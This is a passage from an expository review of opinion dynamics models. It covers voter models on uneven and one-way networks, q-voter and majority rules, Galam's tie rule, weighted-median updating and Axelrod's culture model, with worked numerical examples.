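The number of links per agent varies more in real networks than in lattices. If links work both ways and agents divide their attention equally among their neighbours, an agent's power grows with its number of links, as it does under averaging. Backward walks therefore spend more of their time at well-connected agents, so they are more likely to meet there and they merge sooner.

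Two independent walks are at the same agent with probability p_1² + p_2² + … + p_N². If all powers are equal this is 1/N. Otherwise it is μ2/(N μ1²), where μ1 is the mean number of links and μ2 the mean of the squared number. The inverse,

N_eff = N μ1²/μ2

takes the place of N in the formula for consensus time. Sood and Redner reached it by another route, treating all agents with the same number of links alike.

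Suppose half the agents have 2 links and half have 10. Then μ1 = 6 and μ2 = (4 + 100)/2 = 52, so N_eff = 36/52 × N, or about 0.69N. A thousand such agents should take as long as 692 who all see one another. If each opinion starts with half of the total power, that is about 480 rounds instead of 693. (The factor for an even split, ln 2, also happens to be 0.69.)

If the well-connected half all start with A and the others with B, A begins with 5/6 of the power and wins five times in six. By Sood and colleagues' equations, A's expected share in both halves of the group first moves quickly towards 5/6, and the remaining distance shrinks by a factor of e each round. After three rounds, about 82% of the agents hold A, up from 50%. This rise has nothing to do with A's merits. The share then drifts at random for hundreds of rounds, and B still wins in one run out of six.

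In one of Sood and Redner's simulations, 200,000 agents had eight links on average, and a few had very many. The share of agents with k links fell as k^−2.5. The levelling took fewer than two rounds, and consensus took 1,742. For networks of this type, the formula predicts that consensus time grows as N^(2/3), and Sood and Redner measured growth between N^0.67 and N^0.68.

The formula predicts how time grows with N better than it predicts the exact number of rounds. *Evolution of Discordance* (den Hollander, 2024) reviews the exact result for random networks in which everyone has d links. Consensus takes (d − 1)/(d − 2) times as long in these networks as in a fully connected group, so with three links each it takes twice as long, although N_eff is still N. It takes longer because neighbours have often copied each other already, and copying someone who agrees with you changes nothing. Den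 Hollander reports that nobody has a conjecture for the corresponding factor in uneven networks with two-way links.

Sometimes the formula is also wrong about how the time to agreement grows with N. On a ring, where everyone has two links, it predicts a time of order N, but the actual time is of order N². Koval and colleagues analyse a less artificial case. If each pair among a million agents is linked with probability one in a million, the largest connected piece will have on the order of 10,000 members. They prove that this piece still takes on the order of a million rounds to agree, because it is almost a tree and walks spend a long time in its long branches.

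However, the formula can still work when walks take a long time to get around a network. Fernley and Hirsch prove that it gives the right order of growth for a family of spatial networks where walks are slow but well-connected agents still bring them together.

### Importing and exporting opinions

In the rule described so far, a randomly chosen agent copies a neighbour's opinion. In the invasion process, a random neighbour copies the chosen agent instead. Biologists use this version, also known as the Moran process, to model offspring that replace a neighbour. A third rule picks a link at random, and either of the two agents it connects can copy the other.

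If everyone has the same number of links, all three rules are equivalent. Otherwise, importing gives well-connected agents more influence, and exporting gives them less. Suppose a hub has 100 neighbours who are linked to nobody else, and only the hub holds A. When agents import, the neighbours can copy only the hub, and A wins half the time. When agents export, each neighbour exports its opinion to the hub about once a round, while the hub exports to only one neighbour in that time. A then wins one time in 10,001. Under the link rule, A wins one time in 101.

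For the network where half the agents have 2 links and half have 10, the same approximations give:

| Rule | Power is proportional to | Chance that A wins if the 10-link half start with it | N_eff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import | number of links | 5/6 | 0.69N |
| Random link | the same for all | 1/2 | N |
| Export | 1 / number of links | 1/6 | 1.8N |

Popularity is therefore an advantage only if people seek out others' opinions. If people push their own opinions instead, others keep converting the popular. We can't tell who is influential from a model that doesn't specify which of these happens, and real conversation presumably involves some of both.

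The strength of ties matters as well as their number. In *Generalized voter-like models on heterogeneous networks*, Moretti, Baronchelli and colleagues (2012) let agents copy close friends more readily than casual acquaintances. If each tie is equally strong in both directions, an agent that copies its neighbours has power proportional to the total strength of its ties. A few close friendships can therefore give it as much power as many weak ones.

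### One-way attention

Much attention is not mutual. A columnist's readers know her opinions, and she has never heard of most of them. Avena, Capannoli and colleagues (2025), in *Voter model on heterogeneous directed networks*, study importing agents on random networks with one-way links. If each agent starts with A with probability u, they put the average consensus time at

ϑ × N × [u ln(1/u) + (1 − u) ln(1/(1 − u))]

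where ϑ depends on how many people each agent listens to and how many listen to it. When these two numbers are the same for each agent, the factor is

ϑ = 1 / (μ2/μ1² − 1 + √(1 − 1/μ1))

With half the agents at 2 and half at 10, this gives 0.74, close to the 0.69 of the rougher formula.

The more general version of ϑ counts the people an agent listens to separately from the people who listen to that agent. If everyone listens to six people and has six listeners, ϑ is 1.10. If everyone has six listeners, but half the agents listen to 2 people and half to 10, ϑ falls only to 1.00. If everyone listens to six people, but half have 2 listeners and half have 10, it falls to 0.71. Agreement comes faster mainly when some agents have more listeners than others. Avena and colleagues show that the number of listeners alone determines how consensus time grows with N, while the number of people each agent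 listens to changes only the constant factor.

*Meeting, coalescence and consensus time on random directed graphs* (2023) proves the formula for networks in which the number of links each agent has in either direction cannot exceed a fixed limit. For networks where a few agents have enormous audiences, the formula is a conjecture. Avena and colleagues support it with simulations of up to 3,000 agents, whose results were close to the formula's predictions even for the smaller groups.

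### Does agreement after N rounds count?

On most of these networks, the number of rounds needed to reach consensus grows in proportion to the size of the group. Suppose that people mix freely, start evenly split and each copy someone once a day. On average, ten people will agree in under a week, a thousand in just under two years and a million in 1,900 years.

A committee can therefore be expected to reach agreement by chance. A city would also agree eventually, but not within anyone's lifetime. In the city of a million, an even split would typically shift by only about 1.4 percentage points in the first year.

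An observer there would see the early part of the process. Den Hollander reports that on a random network where each person has d links, the share of links joining people who disagree drops within a few rounds from 2u(1 − u) to (d − 2)/(d − 1) times that. It then hardly moves until the number of rounds is comparable to N. With three links each and an even start, the share falls from a half to about a quarter and then appears to stay there. Reshuffling acquaintances at random speeds up consensus, but with three links each it can at most halve the time.

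Liggett argues that the effects of a large system being finite may take longer to appear than anyone observes it, so the infinite model often describes it better. By that standard, copying in a large, well-mixed population predicts lasting disagreement, with neighbours somewhat more alike than strangers. This partly answers Abelson's puzzle, since both opinions survive even though nobody resists influence. But it doesn't explain why the two sides would harden into separate camps, and their sizes stay steady only because they drift slowly.

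The drift towards consensus is so slow that even rare spontaneous changes of mind can outweigh it. In the city of a million, if each person spontaneously changed their mind just once in a lifetime, those changes would affect the balance of opinion more than the drift would.

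## Copying groups and majorities

When agents copy one neighbour at a time, neither opinion has an advantage, and the group reaches agreement by chance. But people may change their minds only when several others agree. Castellano, Muñoz and Pastor-Satorras (2009) built this into the copying rule in *The non-linear q-voter model*. At each step, a randomly chosen agent consults q random neighbours, possibly with repeats. If they all hold the same opinion, the agent adopts it. If they are split, the agent switches to the other opinion with probability ε.

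Let x be the share of an agent's neighbours who disagree with it. The panel is unanimous against the agent with probability x^q and unanimous on its side with probability (1 − x)^q. Otherwise it is split. The agent therefore switches with probability

f(x) = x^q + ε[1 − x^q − (1 − x)^q]

A panel of one can't be split, so q = 1 gives f(x) = x, which is one-neighbour copying.

### A pull towards the majority

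Take panels of two, let split panels have no effect (ε = 0), and let everyone see everyone. Now let x be the share of agents who hold A. A gains a supporter when the draw picks a B-holder who consults two A-holders, which has probability (1 − x)x². It loses one with probability x(1 − x)². The difference is the drift, the expected change in x per round:

(1 − x)x² − x(1 − x)² = x(1 − x)(2x − 1)

If 30% hold A, the drift is 0.063 − 0.147 = −0.084, so A initially loses 8.4 percentage points per round. When people copy a single neighbour, the gain and the loss are both 0.21 and the drift is zero. Requiring two neighbours to agree hurts the minority because an A-holder meets two B-holders 49% of the time, while a B-holder meets two A-holders only 9% of the time.

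This pull makes agreement fast. Once A is rare, the drift is close to −x, so A shrinks by a factor of about e each round and disappears after roughly ln N rounds. An exactly even split has no drift, but chance soon creates an imbalance of around 1/√N. That imbalance grows by a factor of e every two rounds, so it takes about another ln N rounds to become large.

Majority rule produces the same drift through a different mechanism. In *Dynamics of Majority Rule in Two-State Interacting Spins Systems*, Krapivsky and Redner repeatedly pick three agents at random and have all three adopt the majority opinion among them. They prove that consensus among N agents takes about 2 ln N rounds from an even split and about ln N from a lopsided start. In the city of a million where everyone updates once a day, consensus from an even split takes roughly four weeks, compared with 1,900 years for one-neighbour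 copying.

The initial majority also usually wins. In a committee of five split three to two, the majority opinion has a 3/4 chance of winning, compared with 3/5 under one-neighbour copying. Krapivsky and Redner's formula gives an opinion that starts with 520 supporters out of 1,000 about a 90% chance of winning. Repeated discussion in groups of three is therefore much more like a vote than copying individuals is.

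These results assume that everybody mixes. *Reality Inspired Voter Models* (2018) explains that on a square grid, the outcome depends on who updates. If single agents adopt the majority opinion of their four neighbours, a straight boundary between A and B never moves, because everyone beside it has three neighbours on their own side and one across, so the population stays divided. If an agent and its four neighbours all adopt the majority opinion among the five, the boundary can move, because a group centred next to it has four members from one side and one from the other, who switches. This version always ends in consensus, though some of Krapivsky and Redner's runs first spent a long time divided into stripes.

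Networks of tight communities can also get stuck without reaching consensus. *Statistical Physics Models of Belief Dynamics* (2017) notes that when agents follow the majority of their neighbours, each community can settle on either opinion. Ten communities therefore allow at least 2^10 = 1,024 states in which opinions stop changing, and only two of those are consensus.

### What a split group does

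So far, split panels have had no effect. With panels of two, a positive ε changes the drift to

(1 − 2ε) x(1 − x)(2x − 1)

At ε = 1/2 the pull towards the majority vanishes, and above 1/2 it reverses. Agents with either opinion are equally likely to meet a split panel, so more agents leave the larger group than the smaller one when they switch in response.

With larger panels, when a small share x of the population holds A and the rest hold B, an A-holder almost always meets a unanimous panel of B-holders and switches to B, so A loses about x per round. A B-holder's panel includes an A-holder with probability about qx, and the B-holder then switches with probability ε, so A gains about εqx. The A-holders therefore die out if ε is below 1/q and multiply if it is above.

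Above 1/q, the group drifts towards an even split wherever it starts. Consensus is still certain in the end, but reaching it takes a run of luck against the drift all the way, and the average wait grows exponentially with N. With panels of two and ε = 1, every four extra agents roughly double it. (Starnini and colleagues give the two cases the wrong way round in their review; it is at small ε that the group agrees quickly.)

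With panels of four, there is also a narrow range of ε, between 3/14 and 1/4, in which the starting balance matters. Moretti, Liu and colleagues calculate in *Mean-field analysis of the q-voter model on networks* (2013) that at ε ≈ 0.224, a large group agrees quickly if more than three quarters start on one side, and otherwise stays divided for an exponentially long time. The range seems to depend on perfect mixing, because it disappeared when they simulated random networks in which everyone has four links. In those networks, all starting balances switched from agreement to division at about ε = 0.247.

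*Opinion evolution in closed community*, by Sznajd-Weron and Sznajd, models agents standing in a line, where each pair of neighbours influences the agents on either side of it. If the pair agrees, both of those agents adopt its opinion. If the pair disagrees, each of them takes the opposite opinion to the pair member beside them. From random starts, a quarter of the simulations ended with everyone holding A, a quarter with everyone holding B, and half in a stalemate with A and B alternating along the line. When disagreeing pairs had no influence, unanimity was the only outcome.

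The physicist Serge Galam considered a third possibility, that a tied group sticks with the status quo. Galam, in *Minority Opinion Spreading in Random Geometry*, imagines people discussing a reform in small groups, at lunch or in a bar, and regrouping at random each time. Every group adopts its majority view, and a tie turns all its members against the reform. In groups of four, the reform therefore needs at least three supporters. If a share p of the population supports it, the next round's share, as *Sociophysics* (2008) sets out, is

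p⁴ + 4p³(1 − p)

Support stays constant from one round to the next only at 0%, 100% and (1 + √13)/6, or about 77%. Above 77%, it grows toward 100%, and below 77%, it falls toward 0%. A reform that starts with 70% support falls to 65%, 57%, 42%, 20% and 3% in successive rounds, then to almost nothing.

Odd-sized groups cannot tie, so their threshold is 50%. In groups of six, it is about 65%. In pairs, a single opponent turns the other person, so the reform can win only if everyone already supports it. Galam also works through a mixture of group sizes from one to six, where the threshold is 74% and initial support of 70% disappears in eleven rounds.

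Galam connects this to the French referendum on the Maastricht treaty, where a comfortable lead shrank to a narrow win, and to Ireland's rejection of the Nice treaty. These cases illustrate the mechanism but don't test it, since a lead can shrink for many other reasons. The high threshold comes entirely from the tie rule. *Democratic Thwarting of Majority Rule in opinion dynamics* (2025) gives a threshold of 50% for groups of four that break ties evenly, and 23% if ties always favour the reform. If ties favour the status quo only 60% of the time, the threshold is about 57%. A mild preference for the status quo thus gives a reform's opponents a modest advantage. They get the veto in Galam's example only if nearly every tied group chooses the status quo.

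### Two classes that seldom listen to each other

Majority rule can also keep a population divided when people mostly follow others like themselves. In *Divergence and Consensus in Majority Rule*, Krapivsky and Redner (2021) divide a population into two equal classes with fixed membership. Groups of three form at random from the whole population. If all three members belong to the same class, they adopt their majority opinion. A mixed group does so only with probability h, and otherwise nobody in it changes opinion.

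If h is at least 1/9, the population reaches consensus in a time of order ln N. Below 1/9, it can get stuck with most of one class holding A and most of the other holding B. Anyone who switches opinion then soon meets a majority of their own class and switches back. At h = 0.03, about 97% of each class holds its class's opinion. The population can leave this state only through a rare run of chance changes, and the wait for one grows exponentially with population size.

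Krapivsky and Redner simulated this case 100,000 times for each of three population sizes, starting with both classes evenly split. Some runs avoided the trap and others fell into it:

| N | Typical rounds if not trapped | Typical rounds if trapped | Average over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 24 | 3,300 | 1,304 |
| 80 | 29 | 160,000 | 57,104 |
| 120 | 33 | 8.9 million | 2,477,250 |

The average is a poor guide to any single run, because adding 40 to N multiplies the time in the trap by about fifty but barely affects runs that avoid it. The trap is harder to enter from an even start when the system is closer to the threshold. At h = 0.1, the exponential growth appeared only once N exceeded about 4,000.

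This goes further towards solving Abelson's puzzle than averaging or one-neighbour copying does. Under those rules, weak contact between two communities only delays their agreement. Here the camps keep a steady size even though their members still meet and occasionally persuade each other. But the model takes the classes as given, and their disagreement can last only if they first come to lean in opposite directions. If both lean towards A, they agree on A quickly, however small h is.

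### The median instead of the mean

Majorities also have a counterpart for opinions on a scale. In averaging models, more distant opinions have a stronger pull. *Rethinking the Micro-Foundation of Opinion Dynamics* (Mei, Bullo and colleagues, 2019) argues that this is unrealistic and explains why these models reach consensus so easily. Averaging also depends on how researchers assign numbers to opinions that are not naturally numerical, such as positions from left to right.

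One proposal is that an agent moves to the weighted median of the opinions it hears. This is an opinion for which the agent gives at most half of its attention to lower opinions and at most half to higher ones. If several opinions qualify, the agent takes the one closest to its own. Cheng and Mei (2026), in *Equilibria and Consensus in Mixed Weighted-Average and Weighted-Median Opinion Dynamics*, give the example of an agent who hears 0, 0.4 and 1 with attention weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The weighted mean is 0.5 and the weighted median is 0.4. If the highest opinion were 10 instead of 1, the mean would rise to 3.2, but the median would stay at 0.4.

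The rule has a psychological rationale. If an agent's discomfort at disagreeing with someone is proportional to the distance between their opinions, moving to the median minimises the agent's total discomfort, whereas if discomfort grows with the square of the distance, moving to the mean minimises it.

Agents that adopt the median can disagree permanently in a network where averaging would bring them to agreement. French's three agents, with estimates of 9, 2 and 2 weeks, reached 4 weeks by averaging. Under the median rule, none of them moves. The middle agent hears 9, 2 and 2 and stays at 2. The first gives half its attention to its own 9 and half to the middle agent's 2, so it stays at 9.

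In *Convergence, Consensus and Dissensus in the Weighted-Median Opinion Dynamics*, Mei, Hendrickx and colleagues (2022) trace such standstills to cohesive sets, whose members each give at least half their attention to the set. Once the members all agree, no outsider can change their opinion. Members can still give outsiders up to half their attention, so a cohesive set is a far more plausible description of a real community than a closed group is.

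Cheng and Mei extend the idea to groups in which some agents average and others take the median. An averaging agent fits into a cohesive set only if it puts all its weight on the set's members. They prove that, if all agents keep some weight on their current opinion, consensus is certain from any starting opinions exactly when every two cohesive sets share at least one agent. Replacing median agents with averaging ones can therefore never remove a guarantee of consensus, but whether it creates one depends on their positions in the network. If French's two end agents average and the middle one takes the median, the three agree on 2. If only the middle one averages, they settle at 9, 5.5 and 2.

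Mei and colleagues tested the rule on data from an online experiment in which groups of six estimated the number of dots in an image, saw one another's answers and could revise their own. They used the second-round answers of 71 participants to predict the third round. Predicting that people would move to their group's median gave a median error 46% lower than predicting that they would move to its mean. This is good evidence against simple averaging, but weaker evidence for the median rule, because one wild guess can distort the mean of six numbers. People who only ignored obvious mistakes would therefore also tend to end up closer to the median than to the mean. Both predictions improved greatly when Mei and colleagues allowed for each person's reluctance to move, though the median still did better.

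In simulations of the median rule, consensus was rarer in larger and more clustered networks, which the researchers say matches earlier empirical studies. They also acknowledge that the rule is seriously limited because agents only adopt existing opinions, so two people can never compromise on a new opinion between their own.

### Persuasiveness, strength and closeness

All the agents so far have been equally persuasive, apart from the attention others give them. Mullick and Sen (2024), in *Social Influence and Consensus Building*, change this by attaching persuasiveness to the opinions. Each A-holder on a panel of q has influence p, and each B-holder has 1 − p. If n panel members hold A, the agent adopts A with probability

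np / [np + (q − n)(1 − p)]

At p = 1/2, this is n/q, the same as copying one panel member at random. With panels of two, the drift is (2p − 1)x(1 − x), whose sign doesn't depend on the size of the majority. The more persuasive opinion therefore grows even when hardly anyone holds it. If p = 0.6, opinion A wins about 84% of the time when ten of a thousand agents start with it, compared with 1% when p = 1/2. Mullick and Sen's simulations show consensus times of order ln N for any p other than 1/2, and of order N at exactly 1/2. Panel size makes little difference. A group can therefore agree as quickly as under majority rule but settle on the opinion that nearly everyone initially rejected.

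In social impact theory, which the psychologist Bibb Latané proposed in 1981, some people influence others more strongly than others do. In the model that Nowak and colleagues built on it in 1990, each agent has a persuasive strength, which acts on opponents, and a supportive strength, which helps allies hold firm. Influence also weakens with distance in the social structure, so one forceful friend may influence an agent more than several distant acquaintances. An agent switches opinion when the persuasion it receives outweighs the support. Starnini and colleagues report that attitudes in this model move from a random start to near-unanimity. In later versions without randomness, clusters of different opinions can survive.

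Latané also concluded from experimental data that each additional person adds less influence than the one before. In the q-voter formula, this corresponds to q below 1, which makes the drift favour the minority. With f(x) = √x and 30% holding A, the drift is +0.13, so A's share grows. Starnini and colleagues note that both opinions then coexist for a long time. Nowak's agents still move towards unanimity because they always side with the stronger total influence, and a larger camp usually has more of it even if each extra member adds less. When agents switch with some probability instead, groups speed up agreement only if a second person adds more influence than the first.

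## Copying only those who are similar

In most of the models so far, agents copy somebody very different from themselves as readily as somebody similar. Real people seem to copy more from those who already resemble them, which might explain why their differences last. In *The Dissemination of Culture* (1997), the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked, if people grow more alike when they interact, "why do not all such differences eventually disappear?" He answered that people need something in common before they can influence each other. Those who share a little then grow more alike until they are identical, while those who share nothing stay different.

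In the copying rule, the similarity factor s(x_i, x_j) expresses this idea. How the process ends depends on whether the factor can fall to zero. Suppose that any two opinions leave some chance of copying, however small, and that every member's influence can reach everyone else. A finite group can then get to consensus from any state, so by the general criterion it eventually will, and similarity only delays it. But if holders of some opinions never copy each other, the group can freeze. (For opinions on a scale, the usual version of this is a confidence bound, a distance beyond which agents no longer influence each other.)

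### Left, centre and right

Three agents are enough to show how this works. One starts on the left, one in the centre and one on the right, and all of them can meet. The centrist and either of the others copy each other freely, but left and right never do. At each step, an ordered pair of agents comes up at random, and the first copies the second if their opinions are compatible. Four of the six possible pairs change something:

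| First change | New state | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Centrist copies leftist | left, left, right | Frozen |
| Centrist copies rightist | left, right, right | Frozen |
| Leftist copies centrist | centre, centre, right | Consensus is certain |
| Rightist copies centrist | left, centre, centre | Consensus is certain |

These four changes are equally likely, so the group freezes with probability 1/2 and reaches consensus with probability 1/2. In the cases that lead to consensus, there are two centrists and one agent with a compatible opinion, and the group agrees on the centre with probability 2/3. Overall, the group therefore agrees on the centre with probability 1/3, on the left with probability 1/12 and on the right with probability 1/12.

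In the large, well-mixed group with equal starting shares, the centre also won one time in three. A centrist can copy anyone and anyone can copy a centrist, so if you ignore the difference between left and right, the group follows the voter model with two opinions, centre and non-centre. The centre's chance of taking over therefore equals its starting share, whatever the size of the group. The ban on copying between left and right lowers only the extremes' chances of winning outright. Without it, each extreme would also win one time in three.

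If left and right copy each other, but only once in every thousand opportunities, consensus becomes certain, and each opinion wins one time in three. However, a split between two leftists and a rightist then lasts 3,000 draws on average, compared with three when everyone copies freely. Anyone who watched for only a few hundred draws would probably think the split was permanent.

### How many opinions survive

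Berenbrink, Götte and colleagues (2026), in *The Voter Model with Opinion Graph*, extend this example to any number of opinions and any pattern of compatibility. They represent the pattern as a network in which the nodes are opinions, not agents, and a link means that holders of the two opinions can copy each other. For example, left, centre and right form a line of three. Any two agents can meet, and if their opinions are linked, a coin toss decides which of them copies the other.

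Their first result concerns the number of productive meetings before everything stops. If s_i agents hold opinion i and s_j hold a compatible opinion j, there are s_i × s_j compatible pairs of this kind. A productive meeting between them moves one agent from i to j or from j to i, with equal probability, so the expected number of such pairs afterwards is

½(s_i + 1)(s_j − 1) + ½(s_i − 1)(s_j + 1) = s_i s_j − 1

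The average number of compatible pairs that involve a third opinion stays the same, because opinions i and j are each as likely to gain a holder as to lose one. Each productive meeting therefore lowers the expected number of compatible pairs by one, and the process stops when none remain. So the expected number of productive meetings equals the number of compatible pairs at the start.

The three-agent group starts with two compatible pairs, left–centre and centre–right. Half the time, the first productive meeting freezes the group. Otherwise it leaves a two-to-one split between compatible opinions, which takes two more productive meetings on average to resolve. The expected total is 1 + ½ × 2 = 2 productive meetings, which matches the theorem.

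This average can be far from what usually happens. Suppose 1,000 agents all start with different opinions, and one central opinion is compatible with all the others, but no two of the others are compatible. There are 999 compatible pairs, so the group needs 999 productive meetings on average. But half the time it needs just one, because the central opinion immediately loses its only supporter. In one run out of 500, the central opinion reaches 500 supporters, and the group then needs another 250,000 productive meetings on average. Including the meetings before that point, these rare runs account for about two thirds of the overall average.

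A group that needs fewer changes of opinion does not necessarily settle sooner either. If 1,000 agents hold 1,000 opinions that form 500 separate compatible pairs, the group settles after exactly 500 changes of opinion. But each agent has only one possible partner, and it takes about 3,400 rounds for all the partners to meet. When 1,000 agents can copy anyone, they resolve an even split in a fifth of that time.

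Berenbrink and colleagues also prove that an opinion with s_i supporters survives with probability at least

s_i / (s_i + the number of agents who hold compatible opinions)

In the plain voter model, every other opinion is compatible, so the formula gives the familiar starting share. When compatibility is limited, only an opinion's direct rivals, those compatible with it, count against it. In the three-agent group, the formula gives the centre at least 1/3, which is its exact chance. It gives left and right at least 1/2 each, but their true chance is 7/12, because the agent at the opposite end may convert the centrist, their only rival.

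If each opinion is compatible with few others, many opinions survive together. For example, if 900 equally common opinions form a ring and each is compatible only with the two beside it, each has at least a one in three chance of surviving, so on average at least 300 survive. At most 450 can survive, since two neighbours cannot both last. By the theorem, the chance that 150 or fewer survive is below four in a million. When every agent on such a ring starts with its own opinion, no opinion is likely to dominate, because the largest following that any opinion ever gains is very likely to be only of order ln N.

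These results assume that everyone can meet everyone else, so the disagreement does not come from gaps in the social network. They also assume that the pattern of compatibility never changes.

### Axelrod's model

In the opinion-graph model, the modeler has to specify which opinions are compatible. Axelrod instead gave each agent several opinions and derived compatibility from them. An agent has F features, such as language, religion or style of dress, and each feature takes one of q values, which he called traits. He called the whole list a culture, using the word for anything people learn from one another. With five features and ten possible traits for each, a culture is a list of five digits, such as 8, 7, 2, 5, 4.

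The agents sit on a grid and start with random traits. *The Complexity of Cooperation*, the book in which Axelrod reprinted the article, describes them as villages that can interact only with their neighbours to the north, south, east and west. The process repeats these steps:

1. Pick an agent at random, and one of its neighbours.
2. Work out the fraction of the F features on which the two have the same trait.
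3. With probability equal to that fraction, the agent copies the neighbour's trait on one feature, chosen at random from those on which they differ.

Suppose the agent with culture 8, 7, 2, 5, 4 has a neighbour with 8, 1, 2, 9, 3. They share two features out of five, so the agent copies a trait with probability 0.4. If it does, they share three, and the probability at their next meeting is 0.6. If no other agents influenced them, they would become identical after 5.4 meetings on average. Two agents who shared nothing would never influence each other.

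When an agent copies a trait from one neighbour, it may become less like another. It may also gain something in common with a neighbour it could not previously influence. *Axelrod's model of dissemination of culture* treats the model as a Markov chain and shows that a finite grid always reaches an absorbing state, in which any two neighbours are either identical or have nothing in common. The grid then consists of one or more uniform regions whose borders no longer change.

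In Axelrod's simulations, the number of regions fell with more features and rose with more traits per feature. This may be because both affect how often neighbours start with nothing in common. With F features and q traits per feature, the probability for two random neighbours is (1 − 1/q)^F, which is 59% for five features and ten traits, 35% for ten features and ten traits, and 71% for five features and fifteen traits. The number of regions also fell when agents could interact over longer distances and, most surprisingly to Axelrod, once the territory grew beyond a certain size. An independent replication, reported in an appendix to *The Complexity of Cooperation*, confirmed his key results.

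Long distances do not remove all differences, however. Berenbrink and colleagues point out that with two features, Axelrod's rule matches their model apart from meetings that change nothing, since two different cultures can influence each other only if they share exactly one feature. Suppose a fully mixed group starts with all 100 combinations of two features with ten traits each, equally common. Each culture has 18 compatible rivals, so it survives with probability at least 1/19. On average, at least five cultures therefore survive. At most ten can, because any two survivors must differ in both features.

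One reviewer for the *American Political Science Review* complained that in this model "No one makes choices. No one seeks to influence anyone else." Leaving out power and persuasion is reasonable in a model meant to show how much can happen without them. The assumption that all features matter equally is harder to defend, because it allows two people who agree about a favourite colour to go on to align their politics. In *Weighted Axelrod model*, Kalinowska and Dybiec (2023) let each agent give each feature a weight. An agent copies a neighbour's trait only if their similarity exceeds the weight of that feature. Agents therefore tend to agree on minor features first, which makes them similar enough to agree on major ones. In simulations with 400 agents, the population took longer to settle than without weights and began to break up at a smaller number of traits. Some neighbouring regions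 also kept features in common, and the borders between them kept shifting.

### Why a finite line freezes when an infinite one does not

Simulations cannot show how such a model behaves as the population grows without limit, and for years researchers had little other evidence. In *The Axelrod Model for the Dissemination of Culture Revisited*, Lanchier (2012) proved results for agents in a line who can each interact with their immediate neighbors. Physicists had conjectured that such a line forms ever larger uniform regions if F is greater than q, and breaks into small ones if F is less than q.

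Lanchier proves that when q is sufficiently larger than F, the number of final regions grows in proportion to the length of the line. So many neighbours start with nothing in common that changes elsewhere never open all the frozen borders. For Axelrod's five features and ten traits, Lanchier's formula implies that the average region contains at most about 3.6 agents, however long the line is. With twenty traits, the limit is 1.4. For large F, the proof applies when F is below about 0.567q, so it covers only part of the range in the conjecture.

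The result is the opposite when F and q both equal 2. The four possible cultures can be divided into two classes, 11 with 22 and 12 with 21, so that the two cultures in each class have nothing in common. Neighbours from different classes always share exactly one feature, so they can interact, and an agent who copies the other feature adopts the neighbour's whole culture. The classes therefore follow the voter model at half speed. On an infinite line, voter-model patches grow without limit and every agent keeps changing class forever. A frozen border opens whenever an agent beside it changes class, so no frozen border is permanent. Any two agents become ever more likely to have the same culture.

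The same theorem covers the opinions left, centre and right. If you relabel 11 as left, 22 as right and both 12 and 21 as centre, you get the rule of the three-agent example, which mathematicians call the constrained voter model.

Lanchier and Schweinsberg (2011), in *Consensus in the two-state Axelrod model*, prove that uniform regions keep growing for any number of features with two traits each. They treat each feature on which two neighbours differ as a particle on the border between them. When an agent copies a trait, a particle moves one place left or right with equal probability. If it lands on another particle for the same feature, both disappear, because with only two traits, two agents who both disagree with a third must agree with each other. A border that has a particle for every feature is frozen until a particle from elsewhere arrives and cancels one of them. Lanchier and Schweinsberg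 show that on an infinite line this always happens eventually.

On a finite line, that particle may never arrive. A neighbouring leftist and rightist cannot agree until one of them copies a centrist. An infinite line always has more centrists further away, but a finite group may lose its last centrist before that happens, as the group of three does half the time. In the plain voter model, by contrast, finite groups are the ones that always agree.

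Earlier simulations of left, centre and right on finite lines had suggested that starting with only a few centrists usually leads to a frozen mixture of the extremes. Lanchier explains that this does not contradict his theorem. The frozen lines contain a few regions that cover a large part of the population, alongside many small ones. According to an approximate formula he quotes, if a tenth of the agents start as centrists, the average region grows roughly as N^0.13, so a line a hundred times longer has an average region only 1.8 times as long. The regions grow without limit, but so slowly that the growth may be hard to see in a simulation of any practical size.

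Axelrod's surprising result about territory is consistent with this. In a larger territory, more changes are under way and they take longer to die out, so they are more likely to open frozen borders. The number of surviving cultures may therefore depend partly on how many agents a researcher chose to simulate.

### Small random changes undo the freeze

A frozen state lasts only if nobody ever changes spontaneously. Axelrod called such changes cultural drift and thought them perhaps the most interesting extension of his model, and the hardest to analyse. Klemm, Eguíluz and colleagues tested the effect of these changes in two ways in *Global culture* (2003).

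In their first experiment, they let a grid freeze, changed one randomly chosen feature of one agent to a random trait, let the grid settle again, and repeated this many times. One of the grids had 10,000 agents with ten features and sixty traits, a combination that normally produces many small regions. The largest region sometimes shrank but usually grew, and eventually every agent had the same culture.

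This happens because a small change can end a frozen disagreement but cannot create one in a uniform group. Suppose the three-agent group has frozen with two leftists and a rightist, and one agent chosen at random moves to the centre. If the rightist moves, consensus is certain. If a leftist moves, the group is back at left, centre and right, and reaches consensus half the time. Each such disturbance therefore has a two in three chance of leading to consensus. If everyone is on the left and one member moves to the centre, all opinions are still compatible, so the group always returns to consensus, though sometimes on the centre. Larger disturbances do not have this one-way effect. When Klemm and colleagues replaced all of an agent's features at once, disagreement survived if the number of traits was high enough.

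In the second experiment, random changes occurred continuously, with probability r at each step, whether or not the grid had settled. Without such changes, a grid of 2,500 agents with ten features went from near-uniformity to many small regions when q passed about 50. With them, this transition disappeared, and the number of traits made almost no difference. What mattered instead was whether the group had time to absorb one random change before the next. This takes about N ln N steps, or ln N rounds, so the dividing line is at roughly

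r = 1/(N ln N)

If random changes are rarer than this, the group shares a single culture most of the time and occasionally moves to another. If they are more frequent, differences build up faster than copying can remove them.

The dividing line is very low in a large population. In a city of a million where everyone has one interaction a day, ln N is about 14, so the city stays diverse if more than about one resident every 14 days spontaneously changes a trait. Any real city would surely be far above that level. The cultures in this version of the model keep changing instead of freezing, and the rule that agents copy only similar neighbours does little to protect diversity. When Klemm and colleagues let agents copy traits from neighbours with whom they had nothing in common, the size of the largest region depended on r and N in the same way.

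This is a serious problem for Axelrod's explanation. His mechanism preserves differences only if there are no spontaneous changes, and in a large population that has such changes, differences would persist without it. *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007) describes the later search for the simplest version of the model that could preserve differences despite spontaneous changes. One proposal, in *Local Convergence and Global Diversity* (2011), combines similarity with influence from several neighbours at once. Somebody who picks up a foreign trait is then influenced against it by a group of similar neighbours, so the trait rarely spreads far enough for the two groups to start influencing each other. In simulations, diversity was much more robust than in Axelrod's version.

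### Similarity against status

People also defer to those with high standing, which might offset the effect of similarity. In *Consensus dynamics in online collaboration systems*, Hasani-Mavriqi, Kowald and colleagues (2018) simulated both effects together on 17 networks of users from Reddit and the question-and-answer site StackExchange, each with between about 1,300 and 38,000 members.

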